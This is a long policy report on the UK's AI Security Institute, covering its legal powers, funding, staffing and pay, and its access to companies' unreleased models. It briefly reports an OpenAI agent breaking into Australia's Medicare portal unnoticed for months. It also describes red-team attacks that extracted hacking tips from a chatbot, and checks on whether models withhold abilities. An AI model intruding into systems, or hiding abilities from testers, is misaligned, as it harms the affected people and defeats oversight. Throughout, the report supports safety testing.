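After winning the election, Labour went further. In January 2025 it agreed with the committee that AI needed its own legislation, and said it would "shortly" consult on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). ControlAI says that ministers also promised, in their response to a plan for AI-led growth, to turn AISI from an advisory body into a statutory one. But in November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and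 Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed the lack of statutory powers over model access as a gap in British law. One explanation for the delay, given in Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026), is that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

The main argument for keeping AISI as an adviser is that companies are more open with people who cannot punish them. A developer that shows AISI an unreleased model gets expert testing and risks at most an awkward report. If AISI could block the release, the developer's lawyers would want to control what the testers saw, and its engineers would be slower to mention odd behaviour.

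The counterargument is that companies can also stop cooperating with an adviser. In September 2026, when the White House asked for American reviews to come first, AISI lost its early access for 17 days, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that it can no longer take such access for granted. An adviser may also soften a report for fear of losing access to the next model, and nobody outside would know.

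A British law would have been of limited use that September. Parliament can set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it cannot easily make an American company defy the US government. A company could also respond to a strict law by launching late in Britain, or not at all. The law would be easier to enforce against Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, than against OpenAI or Anthropic. It would be most useful against a company that is reluctant to cooperate only because it is busy or worried about bad publicity.

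Parliament could give AISI a right to test models and leave decisions about their release to somebody else. The committee's report treats these separately, in one part on access to models and another on the "power to stop". A right of access alone would not make AISI a regulator, so it would probably lose AISI less goodwill than ControlAI's licensing scheme. It would also let AISI publish a critical report on a company's model without worrying about losing access to the next one.

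Another body would then need the power to act on AISI's findings, and Britain has no obvious candidate. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators deal with some of the harms from AI but that "no single body co-ordinates" them. The committee thought developers had too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that use their systems, and called on the government to act immediately.

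### The plans of October 2026 and what followed

In September 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, wrote to Narayan about the government's approach to regulating AI. Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He also denied sending a letter on AI regulation to his cabinet colleagues the week before, and enclosed an article he had written for *The Times*.

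Narayan was more definite in his speech of 12 October. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but added that laws alone would not be enough. As an example, he said the law meant to protect children in factories during the Industrial Revolution achieved little until the government created an inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. This is a good argument for expert institutions like AISI, but it also supports giving AISI legal powers, because the 1833 Act let those inspectors enter any mill and AISI has no such right.

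The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published the same day, set out the plans:

- Ministers would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which DSIT had introduced in November 2025 to raise security standards for essential services and their key suppliers. The changes would help to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that escape human control.
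- They would look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses.
- AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre would work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.
- The government would support AI verification, which means checking developers' claims about how they built and tested a system. Details would follow in the coming months.

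*UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the bill would be amended, while the Cabinet Office had promised only to explore changes. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that incident reporting would depend on which organisations it covered and how ministers defined "frontier" and "incident". She also said that reporting is of little use if nobody notices the incident. An OpenAI agent had got into Australia's Medicare portal, and it took months for anyone to detect and disclose the intrusion.

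These plans deal more with incidents and essential services than with access to unreleased models, but they could still help AISI. In March a written question in Hansard had asked how AISI received systematic information about incidents involving autonomous systems in critical national infrastructure. If operators had to report such incidents and AISI saw the reports, it would learn how AI agents behave outside a laboratory.

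The committee published its report five weeks after the speech, and it asked for much more. As well as access to models and a power to stop, its list of ten gaps includes:

- evidence of safety before a model's release
- independent checks on companies' safety claims
- controls on how companies train models and use them internally
- stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, as with open-weight models
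- protection for whistleblowers.

On 30 November Burnham set out principles for AI safety and asked MPs to see the day as "the start of a new conversation about AI", but AISI still has to ask companies for their models.

### What AISI costs

The government has announced AISI's funding in lump sums for different purposes, so the institute's annual cost is hard to work out. The largest announcements are below.

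| Announced | Amount | Purpose | Type of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100 million, for the taskforce that became AISI | Computing infrastructure and public-service procurement | Mostly computing |
| By February 2026 | £27 million, including money from partners | Alignment research | Grants |
| October 2026 | An additional £120 million | Testing, research and technical standards | Probably mostly running costs |

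Adding these sums together would be wrong, because neither of the first two was simply government money for AISI. HM Treasury gave no period for the £120 million, although in the same announcement it promised £10 million "per year" to study AI's effect on jobs. The period makes a big difference. DSIT's whole budget for day-to-day spending in 2025–26 was £1,177.5 million, according to its estimates to Parliament. The £120 million would be about a tenth of that if spent in one year, but less than 3% a year if spread over four.

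The £120 million was about a sixth of the AI spending in that autumn's Budget. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) put the total at more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms.

A founding government should publish the institute's total budget each year, divided into running costs, computing and grants. An institute needs to know its running costs several years ahead because it cannot hire permanent staff with a one-off sum. Computing costs rise as models get larger and tests take longer, and can use up money meant for staff. Grants mostly pay for other people's research, so a large grants programme can make an institute look bigger than it is. Without the breakdown, readers could not tell if AISI's total had gone up while its own testing shrank.

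### Parliament and the auditors

The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, issued a clean opinion on DSIT's 2024–25 accounts, confirming in the National Audit Office's *DSIT annual report and accounts 2024-25* that they gave "a true and fair view" of the department's finances. This is useful, but it covers the whole department, and a financial audit doesn't show whether the institute's tests are any good.

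DSIT's annual report is not much help in judging AISI's performance either. DSIT put AISI under the heading "technology you can trust", where the only indicator was the share of adults who had recently come across potentially harmful content or behaviour online. That share doesn't depend on how well AISI does its job. Better measures would include how many major models AISI tested before release, how long it had to test each one and how often developers fixed the problems it found.

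MPs have asked more searching questions. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened a long-term inquiry on 13 October 2026, and its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the first session. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said they had left over safety concerns. The MPs put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and asked how they worked with AISI. AISI appeared last, alongside senior officials. This was a good order because MPs had heard from both the companies and their critics before AISI had to answer.

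The reorganisation has complicated this scrutiny. The House of Commons appoints the committee to examine the business department, but AISI now belongs to the Cabinet Office. Narayan still has to deal with the committee because he is also a business minister, and the committee has shown no sign of losing interest in AISI. But a less determined chair could leave AISI to other MPs who know less about it. Any MPs who scrutinise AISI need to see some secret material, because it does not publish its most sensitive work. A new institute's founders should decide at the start which committee will examine it and how that committee's members will see classified results.

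### Proposals to change AISI's role

By October 2026, as calls for regulation grew louder, Taylor (2026) was asking in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether AISI was still fit for purpose. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI has been highly effective. But it faces competition from other public bodies and American non-profits, and they want it to become useful in ways that no company or foreign government can take away.

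Their first proposal is that AISI should support Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that check AI systems for customers. They say the sector provides 12,500 jobs and is worth more than £1 billion a year, and cite a government estimate that it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right help. AISI would develop Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, into a standard tool for these firms. It would also help decide what the government should require of firms that check AI in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service could then certify the firms that met those requirements.

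They also want AISI to take on one or two large research problems with ARIA. They suggest verification, and ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. They think AISI could be an honest broker on such questions because it belongs to neither of the AI superpowers.

The research proposal is the stronger of the two, because work on verification suits AISI's skills and does not depend on early access to models. Under the assurance proposal, AISI would again be promoting an industry, this time of testers, and might hesitate to criticise a weak British firm that it had helped to win contracts. The UK Accreditation Service would do the certifying, which gives some protection against this. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that the change would need "a conscious political decision" to widen AISI's mandate.

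They warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff, and say it should not become a research funder or lead the introduction of AI into public services. AISI already funds research through its alignment grants. Its new department is in charge of bringing AI into the civil service, so ministers may be tempted to assign AISI's experts to that work.

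## Hiring and keeping technical staff

In June 2026 AISI had about 200 staff, including more than 100 researchers and engineers who design and run tests and study the results. Three years earlier its department had employed one AI researcher. AISI recruited the other technical staff on salaries well below what AI companies can pay, with help from the regulator of civil service hiring. It has found keeping senior staff harder than recruiting.

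### How the team grew

The latest figures come from *Director AISI*, the AI Security Institute's advert for a new director. The autumn 2023 figure comes from a minister's answer to an MP, on the website Parallel Parliament. The answer probably dates from the two months when the team was called the Frontier AI Taskforce.

| Date | Technical staff | All staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | Not given | AI Safety Institute |
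| Autumn 2023 | 14 | Not given | Parallel Parliament |
| May 2024 | More than 30 | Not given | AI Safety Institute |
| June 2026 | More than 100 | About 200 | AI Security Institute |

From May 2024 to June 2026 the technical team grew by roughly three people a month, after allowing for leavers.

Some other published figures cover different groups of people. According to Hansard, a minister cited "roughly 200 officials" in February 2024, but this included the department's AI policy directorate. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that AISI had "roughly 100 employees", which probably covers only the technical staff.

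Nearly half of the staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) are not technical. Its *Equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks* mentions policy, operations and strategy teams, with people from Downing Street, the national security community and start-ups. A government that wants 100 testers should expect to pay for almost as many other staff to negotiate with companies, brief ministers and do the hiring.

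### Hiring outside the normal rules

The British civil service normally has to appoint people on merit after a fair and open competition. The law lets the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the service justify it. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains how AISI obtained exemptions.

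AISI approached the Commission in 2024. The specialists it wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying, and the Commission accepted that nobody else in government had their skills. In response, the Commission piloted "class approvals". AISI agrees with the Commission on a type of role and how it will assess candidates, including several technical and behavioural interviews. AISI can then appoint people who fit without asking permission each time, but it has to report on them regularly. The Commission allowed only a few of these appointments at first. It raised the limit as AISI's reporting improved, and has since offered the arrangement to other organisations.

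The Civil Service Commission also publishes the names of the best-paid recruits. Its *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 AISI appointments from April to October 2025, all at the pay or grade of a director in the senior civil service. They included research engineers and software engineers as well as a head of testing, a head of alignment and a chief information security officer. The list leaves out lower-paid recruits and anyone whose name is confidential, so AISI may have hired many more people this way.

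All 15 appointments were temporary, with 24-month terms. That is long enough to build a good set of tests, but the terms of people who joined in April 2025 will end in spring 2027. AISI will then have to extend the appointments, find the staff permanent posts or start recruiting again.

Secondment is another of the Civil Service Commission's ten categories of exception. A secondee keeps a job with another employer while working for the government for a fixed time. AISI takes some secondees, but none were among the 15. A secondee from a university or an intelligence agency brings knowledge without any commercial interest, but one from an AI company would be testing products for the government while planning to return to the firm that makes them.

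The AI Security Institute (AISI) used a slower process for its most senior scientific post. Its June 2026 job advert, *Chief Research Officer*, required a two-page CV and a statement of up to 750 words. Shortlisted candidates would then have a fireside chat, a take-home task, a session with staff and a panel interview. These are reasonable precautions for such a powerful job, but a leading researcher with an offer from a company might not wait.

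### Nationality and security clearance

The AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, according to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. Xander Davies, who helps to lead the team that attacks models' safeguards, is American. Non-technical staff need Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain, settled status as an EU citizen or something similar, so AISI usually can't recruit American AI policy experts directly from the US.

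Clearance is a bigger obstacle than nationality. A Counter Terrorist Check, or the higher-level Security Clearance, usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain. Developed Vetting, for the most sensitive material, usually requires ten. A researcher who moved from San Francisco on a 24-month appointment would qualify for Security Clearance at about the time the appointment ended. A British engineer who had just spent several years in California would not meet the residence requirement either.

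GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that these rules can stop experts from sharing their technical knowledge in classified settings. This weakens one of the main reasons for having a government institute, because the people who best understand AI models may be unable to talk freely with those who best understand weapons. AISI can partly avoid this problem by having uncleared staff build general testing tools, which cleared colleagues use on secret material, but that puts a lot of pressure on the few people who know both subjects.

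### What a researcher earns

In September 2026 the AI Security Institute's Misuse Red Team offered research scientists and engineers salaries between £65,000 and £145,000. The institute divides each salary into a base and a "technical allowance", and recruits can spend the allowance as they like.

| Level | Base | Technical allowance | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
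| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The allowance lets AISI pay a top researcher almost twice the base salary, but AISI's 28.97% pension contribution applies only to the base. At level 7 the contribution is about £21,600 a year, compared with £42,000 if it applied to the whole salary. The full package is worth about £166,600 and includes no shares.

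The New York Times reported that many of AISI's staff had turned down "multimillion-dollar" packages from AI companies. At the newspaper's exchange rate, $2 million is about £1.5 million. That would be about nine times AISI's best package for a researcher if a company paid it every year, and more than twice as much a year if the company spread it over four years, as companies often do with share awards.

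The newspaper did not separate salary from equity in these packages, but equity probably accounts for most of the difference. It reported that Anthropic's value had risen from about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 to a possible $900 billion, a factor of 225. A $20,000 holding could have grown to $4.5 million, before allowing for dilution from new shares issued to raise money. A government could perhaps match a company's salary for a few people, but it can't offer them anything that might grow like this.

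The comparison leaves out seniority. Companies offer millions to the most sought-after people, and a junior engineer gives up much less by joining AISI. It also leaves out risk. Shares in other AI companies may become worthless, while a civil service pension is secure, though two years' service earns only a small one. Hours, taxes and housing costs also differ between London and San Francisco.

AISI advertised its Chief Research Officer's job at £230,000 to £240,000, plus an employer's pension contribution of £66,631 at the lower salary. The department had offered no more than £174,000 for a more senior post, the director general in charge of AI and emerging technology (Dunton, 2026, *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*). Most departments would find it awkward to pay a scientist more than a more senior official, but an institute that can't do this will struggle to recruit anyone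 who could run a company's research team.

### What AISI offers instead of money

Geoffrey Irving led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining AISI. He wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that very few senior researchers did technical work close to policy, so he could make more difference there. He was also uneasy that safety research inside a company tends to speed up AI as well as make it safer. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought AISI was the better choice.

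Irving had expected to give up much of his own technical research by leaving DeepMind. In *Reflections on AISI*, written as he left AISI in 2026, he called this a "bad take" and said there was far more scope for independent research than he had thought. AISI has priority access to the government's supercomputing programme, worth more than £1.5 billion. But Irving still thought companies were the easiest place for some work, such as experiments that need full-scale training or complete access to the internals of the best models.

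AISI promises its recruits freedom from product pressure, five days a year for learning, and opportunities to publish. The misuse team has published automated attack methods and work on poisoned training data. Researchers who study chemical and biological weapons have less freedom to publish, so a young scientist who needs papers for an academic career might reasonably avoid joining them.

AISI's job adverts also promise access to frontier models before their release. If companies stopped providing that access, AISI would lose one of its best ways to attract staff.

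Staff who join for these reasons can still leave over how government works. GovInsider reports that rigid promotion structures frustrate people. Irving thought the friction had eased because AISI's results had persuaded officials to give it more freedom.

### Where recruits came from and where leavers went

AISI's early recruits came mainly from AI companies and universities. According to the AI Security Institute, by the end of October 2023 the taskforce had hired leaders from OpenAI and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Jade Leung, who joined that month, had led OpenAI's governance team. The taskforce later added people from DeepMind and Oxford. The misuse team's job advert mentions colleagues who have worked for Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind.

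Nitarshan Rajkumar, the department's only AI researcher when Ian Hogarth arrived, left in August 2024 after two years in government (UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024)). Brigit Goebelbecker, who had worked with AISI's executives on strategy for two years, was due to become head of a charity in October 2026 (the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*).

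The most serious loss was to another non-profit, Resolution, which studies how to make very capable AI systems behave as people intend. Irving, by then chief scientist, left to set it up and to return to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of AISI's alignment team joined him as founders, and more of the team followed. They had run AISI's programme of alignment grants. Irving still advises AISI, so some of his knowledge remains available, but AISI has to rebuild a team it spent more than two years assembling.

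Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* shows how well a charity can now compete for technical staff. The funder guaranteed $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs. Resolution wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. It pays well above the usual rates for charities and universities, though it cannot match the equity that AI companies offer. AISI has 200 staff and reports funding of £66 million (about $88 million) a year. It can no longer assume it is the natural choice for researchers who want to work on safety outside a company.

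These were mostly senior people whose moves made news, so they are weak evidence about other staff. A new institute should publish how many technical staff leave each year and how many of them go to companies whose models it tests.

### Changes at the top

In March 2025 the AI Security Institute's *AISI Team* listed five leaders: Oliver Ilott as director, Leung as chief technology officer, and Irving, Yarin Gal and Chris Summerfield as research directors. By November 2026 Ilott, Leung, Irving and Gal no longer held those jobs. Summerfield was listed as a research director that summer and may still have been one in November.

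Ilott left first, but stayed in government. He became the department's interim director general for AI in August 2025 and now heads the AI Taskforce. Adam Beaumont of GCHQ replaced him as interim director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted that the appointment would strengthen AISI's ties with the intelligence agencies. Beaumont held the post for nearly a year, a long time for an organisation of 200 people to have a temporary head.

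Leung had split her time between AISI and Downing Street since August 2025, and gave up both full-time jobs 13 months later because of personal circumstances. According to the Cabinet Office, she gives strategic advice as vice-chair and has a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. AISI therefore lost its chief scientist and its chief technology officer within a few months of each other.

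Henry de Zoete replaced Beaumont in August 2026. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) describes him as a technology founder who had played a key role in setting up AISI. Trendall's *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (2026) reports that he was also digital director of the Vote Leave campaign and had advised the Conservative minister Michael Gove. A Labour government brought him back, so AISI seems to have support in both parties.

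Nate Burnikell, who became chief strategy officer at the same time, provides much of the continuity. According to his government biography, he was head of safety in the original taskforce and later led AISI's research and evaluation teams as a deputy director.

In June the government advertised for a director to run policy, national security and operations, and a Chief Research Officer of equal rank, with a significant body of research in frontier AI, to run the science. But by November de Zoete and Burnikell were directing AISI together, and neither made his career as an AI researcher. This suggests that the scientist's post was still empty. AISI has plenty of researchers who can judge a test, but it also needs someone with a co-leader's authority who can tell ministers when a reassuring result isn't good enough.

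On 7 September Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a meeting request, and had then offered a date when MPs would be away. AISI had changed both its director and its department in that time. These changes may explain the delay, though they do not excuse it.

### Moving between the institute and the companies

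AISI benefits a great deal from people who have worked in AI companies. Companies don't tell it how they train their best models, but a former employee knows roughly how such a model is built, which shortcuts engineers take before a launch and what to ask when a result looks odd. Companies benefit too, because a researcher who returns to industry after two years at AISI will know how outsiders break a company's safeguards and may persuade colleagues to fix them.

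The risk is capture by the companies being tested. A tester who hopes to work at OpenAI has a reason not to embarrass it, even without any prompting from the company. Testers may also share the assumptions of the companies they came from. Irving thought "groupthink" had helped confine company safety work to a narrow set of methods, and an institute full of former company staff could easily inherit the same habits.

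Conflicts of interest that come from owning shares are easier to deal with than those that come from people's hopes. Hogarth agreed to sell his holdings in AI companies when he became chair, and the rise in Anthropic's value shows how much such a sale can cost. British civil servants must declare investments that their official work could affect. However, the misuse team's advert describes criminal record checks and a fraud database but does not mention shares in AI companies, although recruits may work with people from Anthropic and OpenAI.

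An institute could require every tester to sell any shares in frontier AI companies, but shares in a private company can be hard to sell, and the rule would discourage the people who know most from joining. It could instead keep each shareholder off work involving that company. That works for one or two people, but there are only a few frontier companies, and a small team with several former employees might have nobody left to test a particular model. A sensible compromise would be to require leaders and anyone who signs off results to sell their shares, and to keep other shareholders off work involving the companies they hold shares in.

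Jobs that staff take after leaving are a harder problem. Under the government's Business Appointment Rules, civil servants may need permission to take a new job, and the government can impose a waiting period or forbid them to lobby former colleagues. These conditions can last for up to two years. Few researchers would accept a two-year job if it came with a two-year ban on returning to their profession. It would be better to require staff to report any approach from a company immediately, and to stop them working on that company's models the same day.

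### The smaller American institute

CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, roughly a ninth of AISI's annual funding. If each employee cost $200,000 in salary, benefits and office space, that sum would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computing. CAISI could have more staff if other parts of the US government lend it people, but it has to cover a much narrower range of subjects than AISI.

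The US institute also lost its director after the change of president. Elizabeth Kelly, appointed under President Biden, resigned after President Trump's inauguration, according to *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair* (Goo, 2025). The UK's AISI had the same chair before and after the 2024 change of government, which made it easier to keep staff who had left better-paid work to join. An American researcher considering a government post has to allow for the next president wanting a different institute.

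The UK and the US agreed in September 2025 to exchange staff between their institutes, AISI and CAISI. CAISI probably has more to gain because it is smaller, though AISI would get people who can deal with the AI companies' home government.

### Signs that staffing is going wrong

Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI's technical staff its most critical asset. Ministers and MPs could look for these signs that it is losing them:

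- **Senior scientific posts stay empty for months.** In October 2026 the AI Security Institute was inviting expressions of interest from possible research directors, some months after Irving had publicly urged people to come and do his job.
- **Duties grow but hiring doesn't.** AISI's careers page showed no open technical roles in November 2026. It may simply have filled them, but ministers had promised it £120 million and a larger role in standards the month before.
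- **One departure stops a line of work.** Irving divided much of his time among most of AISI's research teams, and several members of the alignment team left together. An institute can check for this by asking who would run each major test if its leader resigned tomorrow.
- **Contractors design the tests and employees only commission them.** AISI offered bounties for new evaluations in November 2024, which is a good way to find ideas. It becomes a problem when nobody on the staff can say why a test gave the result it did, or when the contractor also works for the company whose model is being tested.
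- **Secret work waits for one or two people with the right clearance.**
- **Many leavers join the same company,** especially soon after testing its models.

Total headcount would not show a loss of experienced staff. AISI could replace ten experienced testers with ten new graduates and still report more than 100 technical staff.

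## Getting access to companies' unreleased models

AISI's researchers can test a released model by paying to use it, like any other customer. The developer of an unreleased model decides how much of it the researchers see and for how long. Over the years, companies have given AISI more access, especially to their safeguards, but they have made few public promises about it.

### What access consists of

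The table runs from the least access to the most. A company can grant several kinds at once.

| What the testers get | What they can establish | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | What an ordinary customer could get the model to do | Whether a refusal hides a dangerous ability |
| An early version, through a programming interface | Whether the model has an obvious dangerous ability or weakness before release | Whether better questions would have revealed more |
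| A version without safeguards | Roughly the most harm the model could help with | How well the safeguards would hold |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether the model failed at a task or held back | Whether the written reasoning is complete |
| Details of safeguards and training | Where to look for weaknesses, and what the model may have learned | Whether the company's account is accurate |
| The weights | What happens inside the model, including some hidden abilities | What much of that activity means |

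*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that the public product is a poor guide to what a model can do. The product's safeguards interfere with testing, and limits on how fast customers can send requests may stop testers from collecting enough answers for a reliable result. Any dangerous capability they do find is already available to customers.

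A programming interface lets testers send questions automatically while the model stays on the company's computers. Testers who can see the model's answers but not its internal workings have "black-box" access, which is what most outside evaluators get, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They can't try every question. A tester who has failed 5,000 times to get help with a nerve agent can't rule out that the next attempt would work, or that a more skilful tester would have succeeded within a few tries.

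A "helpful-only" model is a version that the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Governments want to test one to learn what would happen if safeguards failed, as they sometimes do. It also helps testers attack the safeguards, because they can develop an attack on the unprotected model first and then adapt it as the developer adds protections.

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model gives a useless answer to a question about growing a virus, this reasoning may show whether the model lacked the knowledge or withheld it.

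Information about safeguards and training helps testers decide what to test. If they know what share of the training data covered dangerous biology, for example, they can guess what the model may have learned and design tests for it. The system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, can also explain why the model refused a question.

Some companies could give testers partial access to a model's internal workings, through log-probabilities or fine-tuning. Log-probabilities show how likely the model was to produce each word, so testers can estimate how often it would give a dangerous answer without asking thousands of times. Fine-tuning lets testers train the model further on their own examples, which can bring out abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal. Companies have a good reason to hesitate, because an outsider can use log-probabilities to work out a model's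 size and parts of its design.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its answers. Anyone who has them can run the model and remove its safeguards. With full access to the model's internal activity, testers may find dangerous abilities that questioning misses. A company can let them run these tests on its own servers or premises, so they don't necessarily need their own copy. Charnock and colleagues think companies could manage most of the risk this way, though some of the software for keeping secrets during the tests is still slow and awkward to use.

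### What the companies promised

Sunak obtained the first promises of "early or priority access" from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023. Officials had negotiated that wording without settling what it meant, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). The government then asked for the models' weights. The companies refused because other governments would want the weights too, and because they had spent millions of dollars protecting their models from theft. Officials dropped the request once it was clear they could run their tests through a chat interface, and privately conceded that they should never have asked.

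AISI's request for model weights was premature, though it may not have been wrong. In January 2025 the institute still lacked the equipment and expertise to study them. Irving told TIME that AISI would ask again, "more intensely", if it later needed the weights.

Ten companies attended the testing session at Bletchley Park in November 2023: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the companies had agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models. Donelan went further that December, telling a parliamentary committee that Britain had secured a "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing".

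The UK government's record of the session is weaker than this. Participants recognised the importance of working together on tests, and governments recognised their growing role in seeing that outside evaluations took place. But nobody named a model, a date or a level of access, and no company promised to hand anything over, so a company could have refused AISI access without breaking any specific term.

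The government has since signed memoranda of understanding with three of the companies. The first, *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), is mostly about using AI in public services. One sentence commits Anthropic and the government to continue their research with AISI on what AI systems can do and the security risks they pose. Anthropic also offered data on how people use its models at work.

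OpenAI signed five months later, and the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is even looser. OpenAI's work with AISI "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information, joint safety research and the development of safeguards. Neither company promised AISI access to its models in these documents.

In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), published that December, Google DeepMind agreed to give AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models and information about signs that AI progress was speeding up. The memorandum does not define "priority", so AISI could get a model a month before its release or the day before. It lasts 36 months, until about the end of 2028, although Burnham has since abolished the department that signed it.

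None of the three memoranda is legally binding. All of them allow for other agreements that are, and Anthropic has referred to a separate agreement with AISI. Such agreements may include the terms testers care about, such as how many days they get and whether they can publish. MPs who want to know how secure AISI's access is should ask for these agreements, because they can't find this out from the memoranda.

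AISI also has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* promised shared data and joint publications, starting with ways to monitor models' written reasoning and with AI's effects on the economy. Google DeepMind (2025) added a third subject, whether a model can harm people's wellbeing while following their instructions correctly. AISI gains data it could not easily get elsewhere, but its staff co-write papers with a company whose models they test.

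### What AISI received

In May 2024 the AI Safety Institute reported that it had tested one frontier model before its release, and that the leading companies had shown "real engagement". The institute did not name the model, but it was probably Google's Gemini Ultra, because TIME later identified three models that the institute had tested before release, and the other two were tested later in 2024.

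The House of Commons science committee raised concerns the same month about AISI's access to some developers' models, according to a notice on Wired-Gov. The MPs wrote that if AISI had been unable to test them, it would undermine the institute's mission and its ability to increase public trust in AI, Computer Weekly reported. They also asked the government to confirm which models AISI had tested. The two accounts are compatible, because one known test in six months was a start but less than ministers had led Parliament to expect.

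Access improved in the second half of 2024, when AISI and its American counterpart tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Still, of the 16 models AISI had tested by January 2025, TIME could identify only three that it had tested before launch. The number tested before release would be a much better measure of access, but ministers prefer to give the total. In October 2025, according to Hansard, Narayan told MPs that AISI had tested more than 30 models, a figure that covers tests before and after release.

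By then some companies were letting AISI see a good deal more than a chat interface. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company gave the two institutes during work on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1:

- versions of its models that ranged from completely unprotected to fully protected
- early versions of its classifiers, the filters that detect attempts to get round a model's safeguards
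- the classifiers' scores, so that testers could see how close an attack had come to working
- the design of its safeguards, their known weaknesses and the detailed rules on which requests to block.

At critical times Anthropic's staff and the government testers were in touch every day.

OpenAI gave AISI similar help from May 2025, when AISI began attacking the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. AISI received helpful-only models, prototypes of new safeguards and OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse. It could also read the reasoning of the models OpenAI uses to detect dangerous conversations. OpenAI switched off some protections for the testers and did custom engineering work for them. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies shared non-public tools and safeguard details.

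Neither company listed information about how it trains its models, and AISI was still getting none in May 2026. The companies seem to share most where AISI's work is most useful to them. When testers break a safeguard, the company learns what to fix. It may gain little from letting them study its training data, which could reveal trade secrets. A government might still want the training data more, because it could help predict what the next model will be able to do.

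Outside evaluators have lacked time more than tools. Charnock and colleagues report, based on Anthropic's documents, that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4. AISI and Apollo Research, a British testing firm, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, so AISI had at most a quarter of that time.

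Evaluators can find a flaw in a model within a few days, but they need longer to establish that it has no serious flaw. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that AISI's red team, which attacks models' safeguards, took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually have to rely on the tests they already have. They may not be able to repeat a test that goes wrong before the company launches the model, in which case they will probably have to report without it.

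Continuous access makes the number of days testers get before a launch less important, because testers who have spent months attacking the prototypes can learn a lot from a few days with the finished product. OpenAI did not tie the biology work to a particular launch, and Anthropic let AISI test its systems at several stages of development.

Such an arrangement lasts only as long as the company and its home government want it to. AISI had early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, but in September 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from its pre-release testing. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, AISI could still find problems later, but not in time for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

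### The terms to negotiate

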